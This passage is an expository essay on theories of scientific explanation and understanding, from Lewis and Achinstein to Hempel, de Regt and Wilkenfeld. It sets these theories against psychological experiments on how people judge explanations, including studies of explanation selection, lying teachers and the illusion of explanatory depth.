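A simpler crash than Lewis's, with invented numbers, makes it easier to compare these views. A driver comes round a bend on an icy road at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), where the limit is 40 kilometres per hour. A lorry has broken down ahead, and he first sees it from 80 metres away. Because he has been drinking, he takes 2 seconds to brake instead of 1. If the coefficient of friction on the ice is 0.2, his stopping distance is

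d = vt + v² / 2μg = 15 × 2 + 15² / (2 × 0.2 × 9.8) ≈ 87 metres,

so he hits the lorry. Three people then report on why he crashed:

- The road engineer says that the bend hid the lorry. With a clear view from 100 metres, the driver would have stopped in time.
- The doctor says that alcohol slowed his reactions. Sober, he would have needed only 72 metres.
- The police officer says that he was speeding. At the limit he would have stopped in 54 metres, even drunk.

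Nobody mentions the ice, although he would have needed only about 46 metres to stop on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7. All three reports are true, and each names something without which the car would not have hit the lorry.

For Lewis, the reports differ only in which part of the causal history they describe. Railton would add that some can convey more of the ideal text than others, as when a doctor also describes how alcohol acts on the nerves. Achinstein would count three acts of explaining. Each speaker gives a correct answer, but a report that suits a council deciding whether to straighten the road may not suit a court deciding whether to convict. For van Fraassen, the council and the court are asking different questions, and the engineer's report doesn't answer the court's. But on all these views, the road, the alcohol and the speed make the reports true.

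The selection view has a weakness. The driver's family tree is also part of the causal history, and reciting it in full would give far more information than "he was drunk", but it would be a far worse explanation for both the council and the court. Lewis can fairly reply that nobody wants that part of the history, but then the audience's interests largely determine which explanations are good.

### What listeners infer from the choice of a cause

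The three reporters could leave out the ice because everyone at the scene could see it. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate. According to his maxims, speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. In 1990 the psychologist Denis Hilton applied these maxims to causal explanation. He stressed that someone explains something to someone else, so a good explanation must fill a gap in what that particular listener knows.

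Most of the failures Lewis lists would also count as failures by Grice's standards for conversation. Stale news gives the listener information she doesn't need, a lucky guess lacks evidence, and a jumble is unclear. This seems to support Lewis's claim that explanation has no pragmatics of its own.

But listeners can also use these expectations to learn things the speaker never said. *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2022) gives the example of Suzy, who has to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. She knows one subject well and the other badly, and her flatmate has forgotten which is which. When Suzy says "I got into med school because I passed anatomy", it sounds as though anatomy was her weak subject.

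Their first experiment tested this kind of inference. They recruited 210 people online and excluded 56, mostly for failing comprehension checks, which left 154. Some participants saw two billiard balls head towards a third ball, each through its own barrier. One barrier let balls through 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. Other participants saw an office in which the boss had told one of two employees to stay away, but both came in and a motion detector went off. For some participants both causes were necessary for the outcome, and for others either was sufficient.

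The participants first chose which of the two causes better explained the outcome. The abnormal cause (the ball that was unlikely to get through, or the employee who broke the rule) was chosen by 89 per cent when both causes were necessary and by 32 per cent when either was sufficient. They then heard that someone had seen a similar scene and cited one of the causes, and they had to infer whether it was the abnormal one. On a scale where 100 meant that it definitely was, they averaged 85 when both causes were necessary and 41 when either was sufficient.

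The second experiment, with 143 people, reversed the task. Participants now knew which cause was abnormal and had to infer whether both had been necessary. On a scale where 100 meant that both definitely were, they averaged 74 if Ben had cited the abnormal cause and 27 if he had cited the normal one. Bayes's rule predicts the higher figure well. When these participants chose explanations themselves, they cited the abnormal cause 87 per cent of the time if both causes were necessary and 33 per cent if either was sufficient. If the two set-ups are equally likely beforehand, then

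P(both necessary | abnormal cause cited) = 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) ≈ 0.73.

Kirfel and colleagues give 0.275 as the prediction when Ben cites the normal cause, which would nearly match the observed 27. This appears to be a slip, because Bayes's rule gives 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67) ≈ 0.16. The participants' judgments leaned in the correct direction, but less strongly than the rule implies.

The task also made the inference fairly easy, because Ben could give only two answers and the participants had just made the same kind of choice themselves. In ordinary conversation, a speaker might mention a cause for many other reasons, so listeners may infer less from it.

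It is less clear why people prefer these causes. One suggestion is that speakers cite the cause that would be most useful to control. If both balls are needed, making sure the unlikely ball gets through, rather than blocking it, raises the probability of the outcome from 0 to 0.8. For the likely ball, the increase is only 0.2. If either ball is enough, the two increases swap. But Kirfel and colleagues point out that listeners could learn just as much if speakers and listeners shared the opposite preferences.

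The selection view can accommodate these results, because how likely a ball was to get through and whether both were needed are facts about how the outcome came about. But the words alone don't determine how much information an explanation conveys. The participants learned as much as they did because they already knew part of how the outcome came about. Lewis allows for this, since he says that literal meaning and background work together. It is more awkward for Railton, who measures a statement by what it would tell someone who understands all the concepts but doesn't know the ideal text.

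### An unhelpful witness

Achinstein and the selection theorists agree that whether an answer is correct depends on the facts, and none of them says that a speaker has failed to explain something just because the listener didn't understand. Psychologists have tested whether ordinary speakers agree about this. The encyclopedia suggests that Achinstein may be answering a different question from everyone else, because he describes the process of explaining, while traditional theories are about its logic. If so, the dispute may be merely verbal. One way to check is to look for a case in which the two sides disagree about whether someone explained something.

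Achinstein counts Jon's lecture about black holes as an incorrect explanation. Lewis says that people will readily call such an attempt either a bad explanation or no explanation at all, and he sees no need to choose between the two.

A better case is a witness at an inquest into the crash who saw everything but wants to protect the driver. When the coroner asks why the car hit the lorry, he replies that the driver's paternal grandmother was born and that petrol was on sale that morning. Both statements are true, both concern the causal history of the crash, and he wants the coroner to believe them. On Lewis's thesis, taken literally, he has explained the crash, though very badly, but on Achinstein's definition he hasn't explained it, because he intended the coroner not to understand why it happened.

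The two sides give different verdicts, but they seem to disagree only about the word "explain". They would agree about what the witness said, whether it was true, what he intended and which facts the coroner learned. Lewis would probably accept Achinstein's use of the word, since Lewis doesn't claim that all explanatory information deserves to be called an explanation. Railton, in *Explanation and Metaphysical Controversy* (1989), suspected that the concept of explanation might be "rather thin" and too slight to resolve deep philosophical disputes. He was writing about whether unobservable entities exist, but the remark applies here too.

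Lewis and Achinstein would disagree about what understanding is even if they agreed on how to use the word "explain". Lewis thinks that understanding why an event happened may just be having explanatory information about it. If so, a coroner who learns that the driver had 1.6 grams of alcohol per litre of blood understands the crash a little better, even if the figure means nothing to her. Achinstein's treatment of the speed of light suggests that she doesn't understand it any better.

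Verbal differences can also have practical consequences. Railton compares "explanation" with "proof", a word that people apply to deductions, experiments and testimonials, although these play very different roles in their lives. If the law obliges a witness to explain to a coroner what he saw, the definition of "explain" affects whether he can meet the obligation by reciting true but useless causes. He could do so under a rule that adopted Lewis's thesis literally. He could not under Achinstein's definition, but a well-meaning witness whom nobody could follow would still satisfy it. To exclude that witness too, the rule would have to require that the coroner understand the answer, or at least be able to.

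## Accounts that define explanation by the understanding it gives

Some philosophers hold that producing understanding, or being able to, is part of what makes something an explanation. This view is called *psychologism* about explanation, and for decades most philosophers of science thought that Hempel had refuted it.

### Hempel's dilemma

Hempel's argument goes back to his 1948 paper with Oppenheim. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, in *Explanation classification depends on understanding*, present it as a dilemma, which has roughly these steps:

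1. Understanding is either a feeling of familiarity or empathy, or the recognition that a phenomenon is a case of some general regularity.
2. If it is a feeling, it has no place in a definition of explanation, because good explanations may fail to produce it and bad ones may succeed.
3. If it is the recognition of a regularity, anyone who knows a deductive-nomological explanation already has it, so mentioning it in the definition adds nothing.
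4. Either way, a definition of explanation should not mention understanding.

Hempel called understanding the aim of scientific explanation in passages that Hu (2021) collects in *Hempel on scientific understanding*. This seems to commit him to three claims that cannot all be true: understanding varies from person to person, the quality of an explanation does not, and a good explanation is one that provides understanding. The philosopher Henk de Regt removes the conflict by reading Hempel as equating scientific understanding with having an explanation. Hu replies that for Hempel an explanation is a set of sentences, while understanding is a state of mind reached only by someone who can follow those sentences.

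Hu's own solution is to judge an explanation by whether it would give understanding to *ideal scientists*. Ideal scientists start out puzzled, and they can tell whether each sentence is true, see whether the conclusion follows, and apply the laws to other cases. They don't differ in what they can follow, so the standard is the same for everyone. Hu admits that Hempel never gave this argument.

Hu's reading makes Hempel consistent, but it doesn't change which explanations count as good. Ideal scientists can follow any derivation that meets Hempel's conditions, and Hu agrees with Hempel that to understand a phenomenon is to see it as a case of a general pattern. So the derivation of a flagpole's height from its shadow still counts as an explanation, and Hu accepts this result. On this reading, the shadow answers a geometrical question about the height, though not the question of why someone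 built the pole that high. Anyone who thinks the shadow gives no understanding of the height at all will need a different account of understanding.

Later philosophers challenged different parts of the dilemma. In 1962 Michael Scriven denied that understanding must be either a feeling or the recognition of a regularity. He held that an explanation must be able to produce understanding, and that understanding is no more subjective than knowledge, since teachers test for both in examinations. In 1974 Michael Friedman agreed with Hempel that understanding should not depend on anyone's tastes, but he thought it came from *unification*, which reduces the number of independent phenomena that people have to accept without explanation. De Regt and Dennis Dieks deny that someone who has an explanation automatically understands the phenomenon.

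Daniel Wilkenfeld, in *Functional Explaining* (2014), also rejects the choice Hempel offered, and he thinks it seemed exhaustive for a historical reason. For fifty years philosophers had much more sophisticated theories of explanation than of understanding, so anyone who defined explanation by understanding risked defining it by a feeling. Some readers told him this was unfair because Hempel and Oppenheim never denied that there was a third kind of understanding, and he answered that they never discussed one either.

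### Seeing what follows without calculating

De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, treat understanding as something that depends on skill. Their account has two criteria:

- *Understanding phenomena.* Scientists can understand a phenomenon if there is a theory of it that is intelligible and that meets the usual logical, methodological and empirical requirements.
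- *Intelligibility of theories.* A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognize its qualitatively characteristic consequences without performing exact calculations.

The kinetic theory of gases, for example, describes a gas as a huge number of fast-moving molecules that produce pressure by hitting the walls of their container. Heating a sealed can of air makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. A physicist can see this without writing anything down, and can also see that pushing in a piston would raise the pressure, because the molecules would travel a shorter distance between impacts.

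A calculation adds the amount. Heating the can from 20 to 100 degrees Celsius raises the absolute temperature from 293 to 373 kelvin, and the typical speed of the molecules goes up by a factor of √(373/293) ≈ 1.13. They hit the walls about 1.13 times as hard and 1.13 times as often, so the pressure rises by a factor of

1.13 × 1.13 ≈ 1.27.

The ideal gas law gives the same 27 per cent, because at a fixed volume the pressure is proportional to the absolute temperature. The law is awkward for the criterion of intelligibility, because anyone who can read it can see, without calculating, that the pressure goes up with the temperature. It is therefore intelligible too, although it doesn't describe what happens inside the can. The kinetic theory surely gives a better understanding of the pressure, and that can't be just because people can see what follows from it.

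De Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) explicitly makes explanation a requirement for understanding. In this version, a phenomenon is scientifically understood if and only if it has an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory and is empirically adequate and internally consistent. The kinetic theory may then be better because it supplies a better explanation, but we need something other than intelligibility to account for why that explanation is better.

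Strictly speaking, de Regt doesn't define explanation by understanding. On his account, an explanation that rests on a theory nobody finds intelligible can still be an explanation, even though it gives nobody understanding. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner say in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* that we can describe a theory as explaining a phenomenon without mentioning a person, but it makes no sense to speak of understanding the phenomenon without someone who understands it.

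How intelligible a theory is depends on how well its features fit the skills of its users. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin tested whether he understood something in physics by asking whether he could make a mechanical model of it. In the 1920s Erwin Schrödinger criticized matrix mechanics, an early form of quantum theory, because nobody could visualize what it described. Werner Heisenberg thought that a theory could give understanding without being visualizable. De Regt, whose book covers nearly three centuries of physics, argues that mechanical models, visualizability and various metaphysical principles each helped scientists use their theories in some contexts but not in others.

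### Explanations as whatever produces understanding

Wilkenfeld does define explanation by understanding. His definition is *functional*, which means that it picks out explanations by what they do, much as one might define a painkiller as anything that relieves pain in the right way. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos (2019), in *Functional explanation in mathematics*, quote the definition in full. It implies that a speaker explains something to an audience if and only if:

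1. The speaker produces a representation, such as a lecture, a diagram or an equation.
2. This representation, "when properly internalized", improves the audience's understanding of the thing.
3. The content of that understanding is similar to the content of the representation.
4. The speaker intends to explain the thing, or to cause understanding of it, by producing the representation.

An *explanation* is any content that someone could use in such an act. Wilkenfeld agrees with Achinstein that explaining requires an intention, but he also requires success. By Wilkenfeld's definition, unlike Achinstein's, Jon explained nothing to his baffled class. The lecture's content is still an explanation for Wilkenfeld, because Jon could have used it to explain the action potential to a better-prepared class. Wilkenfeld points out that an attempt to explain can fail because the audience has conflicting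 beliefs, because the material is too taxing, or because someone kills the audience.

The story about black holes in the cell may count as an explanation, though a bad one, because Wilkenfeld requires only that people could use an explanation in an explaining-act *if it were true*. But Jon explains nothing by telling the story, at least if understanding requires some truth. Wilkenfeld leaves the question of whether it does to the theory of understanding.

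The phrase "properly internalized" has to exclude cases in which people gain understanding in the wrong way, such as through the conjuror's spell that Inglis and Mejía-Ramos mention. The other clauses aren't enough to exclude these cases. Suppose Jon gives his faultless lecture in Finnish, which nobody in the class speaks, but a conjuror has enchanted the students so that the sounds make them understand exactly what the lecture says about the action potential. Jon knows about the spell and is relying on it. He has produced a representation that has improved the students' understanding, the content matches, and he intended all of this. But he hasn't explained anything to them, just as he wouldn't have if he had given them a drug with the same effect.

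Defining the right route as "the route by which explanations produce understanding" would make the definition circular. Wilkenfeld instead says that the understanding must arise in the normal way, using the philosopher Ruth Millikan's sense of "normal", which concerns how a process is supposed to work rather than how it usually works. He admits that some circularity may remain, but says that this would "hardly be a disaster" if the account were illuminating. It seems possible to do better by requiring the students to reach their understanding by grasping what the words mean and working out what follows from them. The enchanted students fail this test, and the test doesn't mention explanation.

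The definition would also be circular if understanding why the pressure rises were just grasping the correct explanation of it. Wilkenfeld therefore needs an account of understanding that doesn't mention explanation. Understanding could be defined here as grasping what the pressure depends on and being able to say how it would change if those factors changed. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos instead say that people understand a subject to the extent that they have well-organized *schemas* for it in long-term memory. A schema is a mental structure that lets someone handle many pieces of information as one, as when a chess master recognizes a position at a glance.

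They apply this to mathematical proofs, where an explanation has no causes to cite. For example, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2. Carl Friedrich Gauss is supposed to have seen this as a schoolboy from the symmetry of the sum. If you write the numbers forwards and then backwards underneath, you get n pairs that each add up to n + 1, so the sum is half of n(n + 1). A standard proof by induction establishes the formula equally well, but many people feel that it doesn't show them *why* the formula holds. On one theory, Gauss's proof explains because it depends on a characteristic property of the sum. Others are based on unification or some salient feature of the problem. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos argue that all these features help readers connect a proof with what they already know. This would account for both the theories' successes and the counterexamples to each.

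The result depends heavily on the theory of understanding. D’Alessandro and Lehet, in *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, also define explanation by understanding, but they reject the appeal to schemas. They discuss *calculator numbers*, which you get by typing a row, column or main diagonal of a calculator's nine-digit keypad and then typing it again backwards, as in 123321. All sixteen of these numbers are divisible by 37. One could prove this by checking them all, but a better proof notes that the three digits always have the form a, a + d and a + 2d. Any calculator number is therefore equal to

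1221 × (91a + 10d),

and 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37. This explains the curious fact completely, but a reader who follows it still knows hardly anything else about calculator numbers and has barely improved any schema.

The four-colour theorem shows the opposite. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to check a huge number of cases. They drew on a century of well-organized knowledge, yet mathematicians still complain that the proof doesn't show why the theorem is true. D'Alessandro and Lehet conclude that understanding why something is true means meeting certain goals, such as connecting different subjects, gaining an intuition, finding out what depends on what, or making sense of a surprise. This account fits both cases better than one based on schemas,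 but the goals on the list only resemble one another, so people could easily disagree about new cases.

### The explanation that nobody can grasp

The main objection to all such definitions is that some explanations may be too complex for anyone to understand. As Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues report in *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*, Carl Craver has used the example of a computer simulation of the human nervous system, and J. D. Trout, who also distrusts the sense of understanding, has used a text about the origin of a species. The argument goes like this:

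1. There could be a complete and accurate account of some phenomenon that was too complex for any human to grasp.
2. That account would explain the phenomenon.
3. It could not give any human an understanding of the phenomenon.
4. Therefore an account can explain something without being able to give any human an understanding of it.

The first premise is hard to deny. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a list of their positions and velocities at one moment would contain six numbers for each molecule. Reading the list at one number per second would take more than 300,000 times the age of the universe.

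Defenders of the ontic conception, such as Craver and Salmon, accept the second premise because they think a simulation explains to the extent that it represents the causes and mechanisms correctly, regardless of the limits of human memory. Salmon cared a great deal about understanding, and wrote that causal mechanisms "hold the key to our understanding of the world". But he thought people gain understanding by learning about the mechanisms, and that this understanding isn't what makes the mechanisms explanatory.

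This argument depends on the ontic conception more than it seems to. If "explanation" means the mechanisms themselves, everyone can agree that they operate whether or not anyone understands them. That doesn't contradict Wilkenfeld's definition, which is about representations. If "explanation" means the simulation, Wilkenfeld's side can dispute the claim that a simulation nobody can grasp still explains. Someone who already thinks a simulation only needs to be accurate will accept that claim, but it can't then be used to convince anyone else. The claim does have some intuitive force of its own, and psychologists have tested whether other people share the intuition.

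Braverman and colleagues reply that an explanation needs only the capacity to produce understanding. A liquid that can dissolve salt is a solvent even if nobody ever puts salt in it. Likewise, a correct theory in a lost notebook can be an explanation even if nobody has understood it. They concede that a liquid that by its nature cannot dissolve salt is not a solvent. By the same reasoning, a text too complex for anyone to grasp is not an explanation.

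But "anyone at all" might include beings with far better memories than ours. If it does, nearly every accurate account qualifies, since we can always imagine a mind large enough to grasp it. Requiring understanding then adds almost nothing to requiring accuracy, and Hempel's complaint that it is redundant applies again. Hu's appeal to ideal scientists has the same problem, because they can follow anything. If only humans count, the requirement excludes some accounts, but whether a simulation explains a nervous system depends partly on the limits of human working memory, which can hold perhaps seven items at a time. The most defensible choice is probably to count humans with whatever training, notation and software they could acquire. Very few phenomena are *certainly* too complex for people with that much help.

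Someone who defines explanation by understanding could also say that a text nobody can grasp is only material from which a person might make an explanation. This is quite persuasive for the list of molecules. The list leaves out the fact, included in the kinetic theory, that almost any other arrangement with the same average energy would have produced the same pressure. But a defender of the ontic conception can agree that the list leaves this out, because the fact is about what the pressure depends on, which would be the same even if nobody understood gases.

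The reply is weaker if there is no simpler pattern to find. Mathematicians hope for a short and illuminating proof of the four-colour theorem, but perhaps there isn't one, and the theorem is true only because all those cases happen to work out. Someone who thinks an explanation must give understanding would then have to say that the theorem has no explanation, or at least that the known proof isn't one. Others would say that the cases are a disappointing explanation. The two sides would agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether an explanation has to be something a person can grasp.

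### Is intelligibility subjective?

Friedman objected to any theory that makes explanation depend on the "changing tastes of scientists and historical periods". De Regt and Dieks do make intelligibility depend on context, which changes, but something can be relative without being a matter of taste. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not, in ordinary amounts, to people, whatever anyone thinks about it. Similarly, whether a group of physicists can see what follows from the kinetic theory is a fact about the theory and their training. The physicists might be wrong about whether they can, and an examiner could test it.

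The requirement of empirical adequacy also means that a community can find a theory intelligible and still not understand the phenomena it covers. Astrologers can often tell without calculation what their theory implies about the coming week, so astrology is presumably intelligible to them. They still don't understand why the week goes as it does, because the theory's predictions fail.

A later definition of intelligibility might make it partly a matter of taste. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, defines it as the value that scientists attribute to the theoretical virtues that help them build models, and he allows that false theories can be intelligible. But scientists can be wrong about which virtues help them. A community might prize visualizable theories out of habit long after its members had become better at using abstract ones. The test of whether they can see a theory's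 consequences would expose this mistake, so it is a safer guide to intelligibility than the value they attribute to the theory's virtues.

It also matters whether the relativity applies to understanding or to explanation. Suppose that everyone who can follow the kinetic theory dies in an epidemic. None of the survivors understands why a sealed can bursts in a fire, and de Regt's account allows for this. It would be much stranger to claim that the textbooks in their libraries no longer contained an explanation. Wilkenfeld doesn't have to claim this, because the survivors could learn to read the textbooks. It would follow only from a theory that required the current community *actually* to understand.

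D'Alessandro and Lehet add that minds are similar enough that the same things give most people understanding. That is plausible for Gauss's pairs of numbers, but less so for quantum theory in the 1920s. Schrödinger said that what we cannot comprehend in terms of space and time "we cannot understand at all". By de Regt and Dieks's criterion, this may have been true of Schrödinger, but whether Heisenberg understood the theory depended on what he could do with matrix mechanics.

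## How people judge explanations

The simulation that nobody can follow counts against psychologism only if it is an explanation, and the philosophers who use the example mostly trust their own sense that it is. Braverman and colleagues point out that this amounts to a guess about how scientists use the word "explanation", which psychologists can check. Several teams have asked people to judge invented cases of this kind. Others have compared how well people feel they understand something with how well they can explain it.

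### An account that nobody can follow

Braverman and colleagues recruited 297 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and discarded 38 surveys from people who had already taken part, leaving 259. Each participant read three stories in which a scientist produces a text or a computer simulation about the origin of life, colour experiences or gamma-ray bursts. In one story, the little-known Dr Nikro posts calculations that would let any specialist in his field understand how the brain really generates colour experiences. In other versions, the account describes only a way the brain might do this, describes a possible way that later proves wrong, or is so complex or exotic that nobody could understand it.

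Participants then rated, from −3 to +3, how far they agreed that the text or simulation "constitutes an explanation". (They rated separately whether it was a good or satisfying one.) The researchers compared people who had taken at least five university science courses with people who had taken fewer. These are the mean ratings, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Account in the story | Fewer than five courses | Five or more courses |
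|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.29 (37) | 0.77 (26) |
| Possibly accurate | 1.31 (58) | 0.97 (32) |
| Once seemed possible, but false | −0.14 (51) | 0.09 (22) |
| Intelligible only to beings with better memories | 0.35 (57) | 0.29 (28) |
| Intelligible only to beings who can think in extra dimensions | −0.24 (62) | −0.36 (28) |
| Text too complex for anyone | −0.71 (21) | −0.73 (22) |
| Text too exotic for anyone | −0.86 (71) | −1.10 (30) |
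| Simulation too complex for anyone | −0.61 (59) | −0.37 (27) |

Because they made 18 comparisons, the researchers counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0027. In the less trained group, all three accounts that nobody could understand scored significantly lower than the accurate one, but in the more trained group only the exotic text did. The complex text (p = 0.004) and the simulation (p = 0.028) missed the threshold. Braverman and colleagues suggest that people who know some science have seen how much we can analyse and visualize complex systems, so they may not have believed that nobody could ever understand these.

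The simulation matters most for the argument against psychologism because it is closest to Craver's example. The more trained participants gave it an average rating of −0.37, so on average they neither accepted it as an explanation nor firmly rejected it. This counts against the view that it is obviously an explanation.

Braverman and colleagues also tentatively conclude that scientists don't require an explanation to be accurate. Falsity lowered the ratings by 1.43 points in the less trained group, which was significant, and by 0.68 points in the more trained group, which was not. But the second figure comes from only 26 ratings of the accurate account and 22 of the false one. Those ratings varied so widely that the average would have had to fall by about 1.7 points to be significant, so even a drop as large as the less trained group's would not have been enough. The experiment therefore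 gives little reason to think that science training makes people more tolerant of false explanations. Both groups also gave the false account an average rating close to zero, so neither group clearly endorsed it.

The ratings also bear on whether "intelligible to anyone" should include imaginary beings with far better minds than ours. The less trained participants rated accounts lower if only such beings could understand them. The more trained participants' ratings did not drop significantly, but their groups were again small, and five university courses is less training than scientists have.

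In 2014 Jonathan Waskan, who worked on this study, published further experiments with Ian Harmon, Zachary Horne and others, which Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo describe. The first experiment uses a story in which a scientist builds a model of what causes the gamma-ray bursts from a distant galaxy. In one version, the scientist understands the cause by using the model. In another, nobody has understood it yet, but a competent scientist who examined the model could. In the third, the model predicts well but is too complex for anyone to understand. Participants agreed more strongly that the model constitutes an explanation in the first version than in either of the others.

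Later experiments in the series used a less direct question. Participants read a story that didn't call the model an explanation, then judged from the story whether the model likely provided one. Both laypeople and scientists said yes more often if someone in the story had actually understood the bursts.

This goes further than the claim that an explanation only needs the capacity to produce understanding. Taken literally, it implies that a correct theory in a lost notebook isn't an explanation until somebody reads and understands it. But Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo noticed another difference between the stories. When the scientist understood the model, they did so by detecting high-level patterns in it. When nobody had understood it yet, participants had only the narrator's assurance that someone would eventually find such patterns. Participants may have thought that an explanation needs high-level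 patterns, and treated the scientist's understanding as evidence that the model had some. A defender of the ontic conception could accept this interpretation.

### Whether the speaker and the listener must understand

Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo therefore chose simpler, everyday explanations, which left less room for such assumptions. They also used a finding that Joshua Knobe reported in 2003. A businessman hears that a plan will make money and also affect the environment, and he goes ahead for the money. If the plan harms the environment, people tend to say that he harmed it intentionally, but if the plan helps the environment, they tend to say that he helped it unintentionally. Psychologists call this the *side-effect effect*. It also occurs when people judge whether he *knew* what would happen, although he was told in both cases.

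One theory is that people learn more about someone's mind when he breaks a norm, because he must have had a strong reason to do it. Whatever the cause, the effect occurs mainly in judgments about mental states. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo reasoned that if it also occurs when people judge whether someone *explained* something, those judgments probably depend on mental states too.

In the first of three studies, 209 people read about a company chairman who approves a plan with a side effect. When the side effect broke a norm, people agreed more strongly that the chairman understood why it would happen than when it complied with one.

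In the second study, with 292 people, a vice-president briefly tells the chairman how the plan will harm the environment, or how it will turn the company's products black. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave an average of 5.80 to the claim that the vice-president had offered an explanation when the side effect broke a norm, and 5.46 when it didn't. For the claim that the chairman understood, the averages were 5.30 and 4.66. Breaking a norm made no significant difference to participants' estimates of whether an unreliable tape recorder had captured the conversation, so it didn't simply raise every rating.

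A statistical analysis suggested that the norm affected judgments of explanation through judgments of understanding. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo found no significant effect in the other direction, but it came so close to significance that this comparison is only weak evidence.

The third study is the most informative. It told 382 people outright whether the vice-president understood why the plan would harm the environment, and whether the chairman did. In every version the vice-president says that increased production will raise carbon emissions by 25 per cent. The ratings for whether he offered an explanation were:

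- 5.70 if both men understood
- 4.78 if only the vice-president understood
- 3.93 if only the chairman understood
- 3.08 if neither did

The study helps us judge Jon's faultless but baffling lecture, which counts as explaining on Achinstein's account but not on Wilkenfeld's. The closest case, in which only the vice-president understood, was rated 4.78, above the midpoint of 4. On the whole, participants still called it an explanation, though they thought a listener's failure to understand made it less of one.

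The question's wording may have favored Jon's side, since a person can *offer* an explanation that nobody understands. In a supplementary study with about 1,250 people, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo compared this wording with the claim that what the vice-president said "amounted to" an explanation. The average was 5.43 with the original wording and 4.78 with "amounted to".

The speaker's own understanding mattered about twice as much as the listener's, which neither Achinstein nor Wilkenfeld predicts. Perhaps people think that speakers who don't understand what they say are only repeating it.

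Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo argue that understanding is the only mental state that matters here, because the side-effect effect disappeared once they told participants whether the chairman understood. The average ratings were 4.40 when the plan broke the norm and 4.33 when it complied. But this difference has a margin of error of nearly 0.4 points, so an effect as large as the 0.34 points in the second study is still possible. Breaking the norm also seemed to raise the ratings when the chairman understood and lower them when he didn't, and these differences partly cancelled out in the averages.

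The results can also still be read without psychologism. Participants saw only a summary of the vice-president's "brief description", so those who learned that the chairman understood it may have assumed it was fuller or clearer than they otherwise would have. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo reply that this wouldn't explain why the side-effect effect disappeared, but that disappearance is their least secure finding. Showing participants the full speech and varying only whether the chairman understands it would help test this reading.

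### Teachers who know better

What the vice-president says is true in all these stories about the chairman. *Lying by explaining* (Gaszczyk and Krogulska 2024) tested explanations that the speaker knows to be false. In one story, John, who teaches physics to primary school children at a summer camp, teaches them Bohr's model of the atom although he knows it is false. In one version, he does this because a better model would only confuse the children. In the other, he wants to deceive them about the atom and also knows that the better model would be more work. In both versions, the children come to understand something about the structure of an atom.

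Many philosophers define a lie as an insincere assertion, roughly a statement that the speaker believes to be false. On that definition John lies in both versions. Gaszczyk and Krogulska expected ordinary speakers to distinguish between them, and tested this with four stories in two experiments, with 120 and 119 people. These are the percentages who agreed at least somewhat that the teacher was lying, and that the teacher explained the topic:

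| False lesson | Lying (means well) | Lying (deceives) | Explained (means well) | Explained (deceives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr's atom | 32 | 70 | 80 | 62 |
| Evolution, simplified | 43 | 78 | 68 | 63 |
| Planets in circular orbits | 57 | 90 | 90 | 66 |
| Newton's laws of motion | 37 | 78 | 87 | 75 |

The teacher's intention affects whether people call a false lesson a lie. In a third experiment, with 179 people, some stories left out the teacher's intention, and participants judged those teachers much as they judged well-meaning ones. Still, a large minority said that even well-meaning teachers were lying, and a majority said so about the teacher in the story about planets. Gaszczyk and Krogulska suggest that this teacher had less excuse, because saying "elliptical" would have been just as easy as saying "circular".

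The last two columns are more important for theories of explanation. On Achinstein's definition, nobody can explain something with an answer he knows to be false, so John hasn't explained the atom, even if his motives are kind. Four in five participants disagreed. They also seem to disagree with strict factivism, at least about how to use the word "explain". The effect of deceit on this judgment is less certain, since it was significant for only two of the four stories. It disappeared in the third experiment, where between 70 and 85 per cent said that the teacher had explained the topic, whatever the teacher's intention.

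About a third of the participants who read about well-meaning teachers in the first experiment didn't accept that the teacher knew the explanation was false. Gaszczyk and Krogulska kept these participants' answers because leaving them out made little difference to the main results.

Participants here seem much more tolerant of falsehood than those in Braverman and colleagues' study, but they judged different cases. Planetary orbits are nearly circular, and Newton's laws are very accurate at everyday speeds. The false accounts in the earlier study were hypotheses that had turned out to be wrong. People may well accept an approximation as an explanation and still reject a failed hypothesis. Participants in one study also judged whether a teacher explained something, while those in the other judged whether a text was an explanation.

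### When understanding is only a feeling

People also have to judge their own understanding, and they are not very good at it.

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices work and rated their understanding again, this time lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Most people can use a lock and know that a key turns something inside it, but when they try to explain it, they find they can't say what the pins do.

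People's ratings of their own understanding also fell when they tried to explain natural phenomena such as the tides. They were much better at judging how well they knew the plot of a film or how to carry out a procedure, so the illusion wasn't just general overconfidence. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake what they can work out while looking at a device for something they already know. Philip Fernbach and colleagues later found a similar drop in ratings when people tried to explain how political policies would work.

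Other experiments concern explanations that other people provide. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave participants descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation that was either good or circular. One finding was that people who know something overestimate how many others know it, and its circular explanation was that people make more mistakes when they have to judge what others know. Half of the explanations also mentioned the brain, in a way that added nothing to the reasoning. People with no training in neuroscience found explanations, especially the bad ones, more satisfying when they included the irrelevant neuroscience. It also swayed students on a neuroscience course, but not experts.

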